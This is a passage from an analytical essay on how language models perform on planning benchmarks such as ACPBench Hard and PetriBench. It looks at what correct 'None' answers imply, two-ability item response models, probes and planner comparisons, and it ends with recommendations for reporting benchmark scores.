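| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 50 | 9 | 47 | 62 |
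| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 68 | 13 | 49 | 78 |

All of these models are more than a year old, so the scores don't show what current frontier models can do.

The scores also don't follow computational difficulty, since most models did best on next-action questions, which require optimal planning. Guessing helps on these questions. A program that picked an applicable action at random would be right about 24% of the time, averaged over the thirteen domains, and the four small and medium models scored between 17% and 25%.

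The output limit probably lowered some scores. DeepSeek R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, scored below DeepSeek V3 on three of the four types. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 32,768 tokens and answered 93% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 26% for o1-preview in the original tests. But Qwen scored only 6.9% on action reachability, so a tight limit doesn't explain the low scores on those questions.

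### What the correct answers contain

Nine of o1-preview's 16 correct answers on action reachability were "None", and another four said that a block cannot be stacked on or unstacked from itself. All eight of o1-mini's correct answers were "None".

Justifying "None" takes a lot of work, because a model has to find a way to make each action applicable. A model that answers "None" may have done this, or it may have failed to think of an impossible action. To tell these apart, we would need to know how often o1-preview answered "None" when some action was unreachable, which Kokel and colleagues do not report.

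According to the published counts, at least nine of the 130 questions have the answer "None", so a program that always gave this answer would score at least 6.9%. Twelve of the fifteen models scored less than that.

The answers about blocks don't require much reasoning about the particular task either. No block can ever be stacked on itself, so a model that knows this can use it to answer all ten blocks-world questions. Only 3 of o1-preview's 16 correct answers (2.3% of all questions) might have depended on working out what can happen from a particular state. The 12% score is therefore very weak evidence that the model can reason over many steps.

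A low score is also weak evidence that a model can't reason about reachability. In the twenty-car ferry question, the stored answer is `(sail l0 l0)`. The English text describes sailing only as travel "from location ?from to location ?to", and the rule that the two locations must differ appears only in the PDDL. A model could reasonably consider a voyage from l0 to l0 pointless but allowed, reply "None", and score 0. When Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the PDDL as well as the English text, its score rose from 5% to 9% on action reachability, from 32% to 37% on reachability and from 12% to 19% on landmarks. Missing rules explain some of its errors, but most remained after the PDDL was added.

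The ferry domain also suggests one reason why models score so much higher on propositions than on actions. All the eligible propositions are reachable but some actions are not, so a model that always replied "None" would get every ferry question about propositions right and every one about actions wrong. Kokel and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra work of considering all of an action's preconditions together. This is plausible, but a difference in how often "None" is correct would also produce a gap.

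Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.1 8B both scored 33% on propositions, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both scored 32%. The scores could be this similar if the correct answer was "None" for about a third of the questions and these models almost always answered "None". The published totals are not detailed enough to test this.

Some landmark questions also have the answer "None", because the task has no landmark outside the initial state and the goal. These questions account for 13 of o1-mini's correct answers, about a quarter, and 8 of o1-preview's, about a ninth.

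### Evidence for two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, posted in July 2026, offers a different explanation for the low scores. Its authors argue that planning uses two separate abilities, only one of which improves as models get larger or reason for longer.

They tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters on all 1,040 questions under three conditions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step before answering. In the third, it worked as an agent that kept files of the states it had visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers.

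The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, each combination of a model and a condition counts as one test taker. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

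θ₁ and θ₂ are the two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties for each. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If a model is 3 units above the difficulty on one ability and 3 below on the other, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. In a model that added the two differences, it would be 50%.

The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers checking and applying individual actions. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers working out what is reachable and what every plan must include. A regression on the estimated abilities gave these coefficients:

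| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| agent with files instead of direct answers | +1.97 | −1.19 |

The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version. It also did better on two standard measures that penalize extra parameters. The real task labels fitted better than all 1,000 shuffled versions the researchers tried. This shows that the question types differ systematically, but the differences could come from their formats as well as from separate abilities. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's division into types may have contributed to the result.

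Applicability questions are a problem for that interpretation. They concern only the current state, yet their estimated difficulty for structural enumeration is 1.06, higher than for reachability (0.50) or landmarks (0.64). Like those types, they require the model to produce an answer from many candidates, so the second ability may partly be about producing answers in general. The yes-or-no results fit this reading. With step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy on action reachability was 63% for yes-or-no questions and 2.8% for open-ended ones, though guessing alone gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions.

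Scores on reachability questions can change even when the ability estimate is flat. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of them correctly, about twice the average for all the models. The analysis attributes such gains mostly to operational reasoning. On the original benchmark, reachability scores fell from 33% to 28% to 26% as Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, but o1-preview and GPT-OSS-120B, which are trained to reason at length, scored about twice as high as the Llama models.

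The researchers also trained linear probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer is correct. The probes were right 88% of the time on questions about an action's effects, 71% on reachability, and about 58% on landmarks and action reachability. This suggests the models often lack the relevant information on the last two types, although it could be present in a form a linear probe cannot detect.

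An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B tested more directly whether searching is the obstacle. The researchers used a planner to work out what was reachable and put the results in the prompt. They also had the model write and run its own program to work this out.

| Help given | Reachability | Action reachability | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| step-by-step reasoning only | 56.9% | 6.9% | 53.8% |
| its own search program | 35.4% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
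| full results from the planner | 70.0% | 10.0% | 52.3% |

The planner's results helped on reachability questions, so some errors seem to come from failing to work out what is reachable. A deliberately wrong list lowered accuracy by about 20 points compared with no list, which shows that the model used the information. The model's own programs mostly failed because they encoded the task wrongly.

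The action results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Given a complete list of reachable actions, or a summary if the list was too long for the prompt, the model only had to name an action that wasn't reachable, or reply "None" if every action was. It still got 90% of the questions wrong. With full results, it answered 13 correctly, while always replying "None" would have scored at least nine. Searching therefore can't be the main obstacle on these questions. The model may not consider odd actions such as sailing from l0 to l0, or it may misread the task.

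When asked for an impossible action in a logistics problem, a model named an immediately possible flight between two airports. It had misread the task, inferring which locations were airports from where the airplane started instead of using the task's list. Checking the action against the current state would have exposed the error without any search.

### Newer models on related questions

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on similar questions about Petri nets. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others, much as actions change propositions. One question is whether a given transition can ever fire, which corresponds to action reachability. Others are whether the net can reach a deadlock, where no transition can fire, and whether the number of tokens stays bounded. For each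 of these questions, the answer is "yes" for half of the nets, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

The table shows accuracy on the hardest of three levels, in percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Deadlock | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 79.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.0 | 69.0 |

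A model has to rule out a deadlock in every reachable state to answer correctly that a net has none. Reasoning for longer was enough to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on these questions from chance to 92%. Its accuracy over all question types at this level rose from 31.3% to 77.8%.

Koussios and colleagues also had an AI agent classify 2,960 wrong answers by the point where the reasoning first failed. With more reasoning effort, models made about as many errors in applying transitions, but fewer in searching and in drawing general conclusions. This is the reverse of the pattern in the smaller models on ACPBench Hard. The sample included at most three errors for each combination of model, level, question type and answer, so it doesn't give exact error rates, but the pattern is evidence against a general limit on structural reasoning.

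These results don't show how the same models would do on ACPBench Hard. The questions have yes-or-no or numerical answers, so a model never has to come up with an unreachable transition. The nets are also artificial, and the researchers built most of them around a structure that determines the answer. They did check for obvious shortcuts. A simple statistical model that used only counts of places, transitions and tokens beat guessing by at most four percentage points.

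### Finding plans and recognizing that none exists

Newer models are much better at producing plans than older ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared them with leading planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains. The models received the PDDL, had one attempt and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. A second test replaced all meaningful names with random strings.

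| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar, a 2023 competition winner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planner | 204 | 204 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of this progress came within a few model generations. Some tasks were large, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world, and several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. Results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

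These scores are easy to interpret because VAL executed every plan, and the grader never had to decide what a failure meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, and its score doesn't depend on whether the model could have explained why.

A model that is good at finding plans can't necessarily show that no plan exists. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This method works for any legal arrangement, but it doesn't show that a block can never be on top of itself. The prompt was also only a request for a plan and didn't include "no plan exists" as a possible answer, so the experiment couldn't measure whether models recognize impossible goals.

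In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured both skills in the same models. They gave the models 40 solvable and 10 unsolvable tasks and told them that they could declare a task unsolvable. They made the unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city.

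GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognized only 3 of the 10 unsolvable ones. Across all methods, the models together recognized an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. When they had to give a complete answer at once, 13 of their 22 successes were on a single task, in which a robot's grippers can never pick anything up. They wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts.

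The models thus almost always assumed that a plan existed. On ACPBench Hard, the same tendency would earn points whenever the correct answer is "None", which means that everything is possible. The four models tested, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old and not trained for long reasoning, so newer ones may do much better. The result still shows that a model can be much better at one skill than the other, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend reporting the two skills separately.

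*Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) shows the problem with a combined score. Llama 3.3 70B led the tested models with 77% valid plans, largely because it was better at recognizing problems with no plan, which counted toward the same total. A reader who saw only that figure could mistake it for a measure of how well the model finds plans.

### What to publish with the scores

A benchmark with questions about unreachability should publish enough detail for readers to tell such cases apart:

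- **How the grader settled each answer.** The shares settled by stored answers, by a plan, by a proof that no plan exists, and not at all show how much of the score depends on the planner. Undecided answers also determine the score interval.
- **How often "None" is correct.** Accuracy on these questions should appear separately from accuracy on the rest, along with how often each model replied "None". If 13 of 130 questions have this answer, a model that always gives it scores 10%, the same as a model that names 13 impossible actions and gets every "None" question wrong.
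- **Scores of simple programs.** One could always reply "None", and another could name an action that uses the same object twice. A model's lead over these programs is more informative than its raw score.
- **How hard the correct answers are to prove.** A breakdown by the method needed, from the delete relaxation to exhaustive search, would show whether a model ever gets beyond the easy ones. The number of states that the skip rule removed belongs here too.
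- **Results for each domain.** One fact about blocks can answer ten questions, so 130 questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.
- **The replies themselves.** Readers could then look for cut-off answers and parsing errors, and grade everything again if a stored answer turns out to be wrong.

For its experiment with planner results, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* used a program based on Fast Downward to check the candidate answers to all 390 reachability, action and landmark questions. In the grid domain, it proved that a proposition on the stored list of non-landmarks is a landmark, so any model that named it lost a point for a correct answer. It reports one question with an action whose status was still unresolved after 600 seconds. Complete or nearly complete labels for these questions therefore seem feasible, and the maintainers could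 use them to work out most of this breakdown from the replies they already have.
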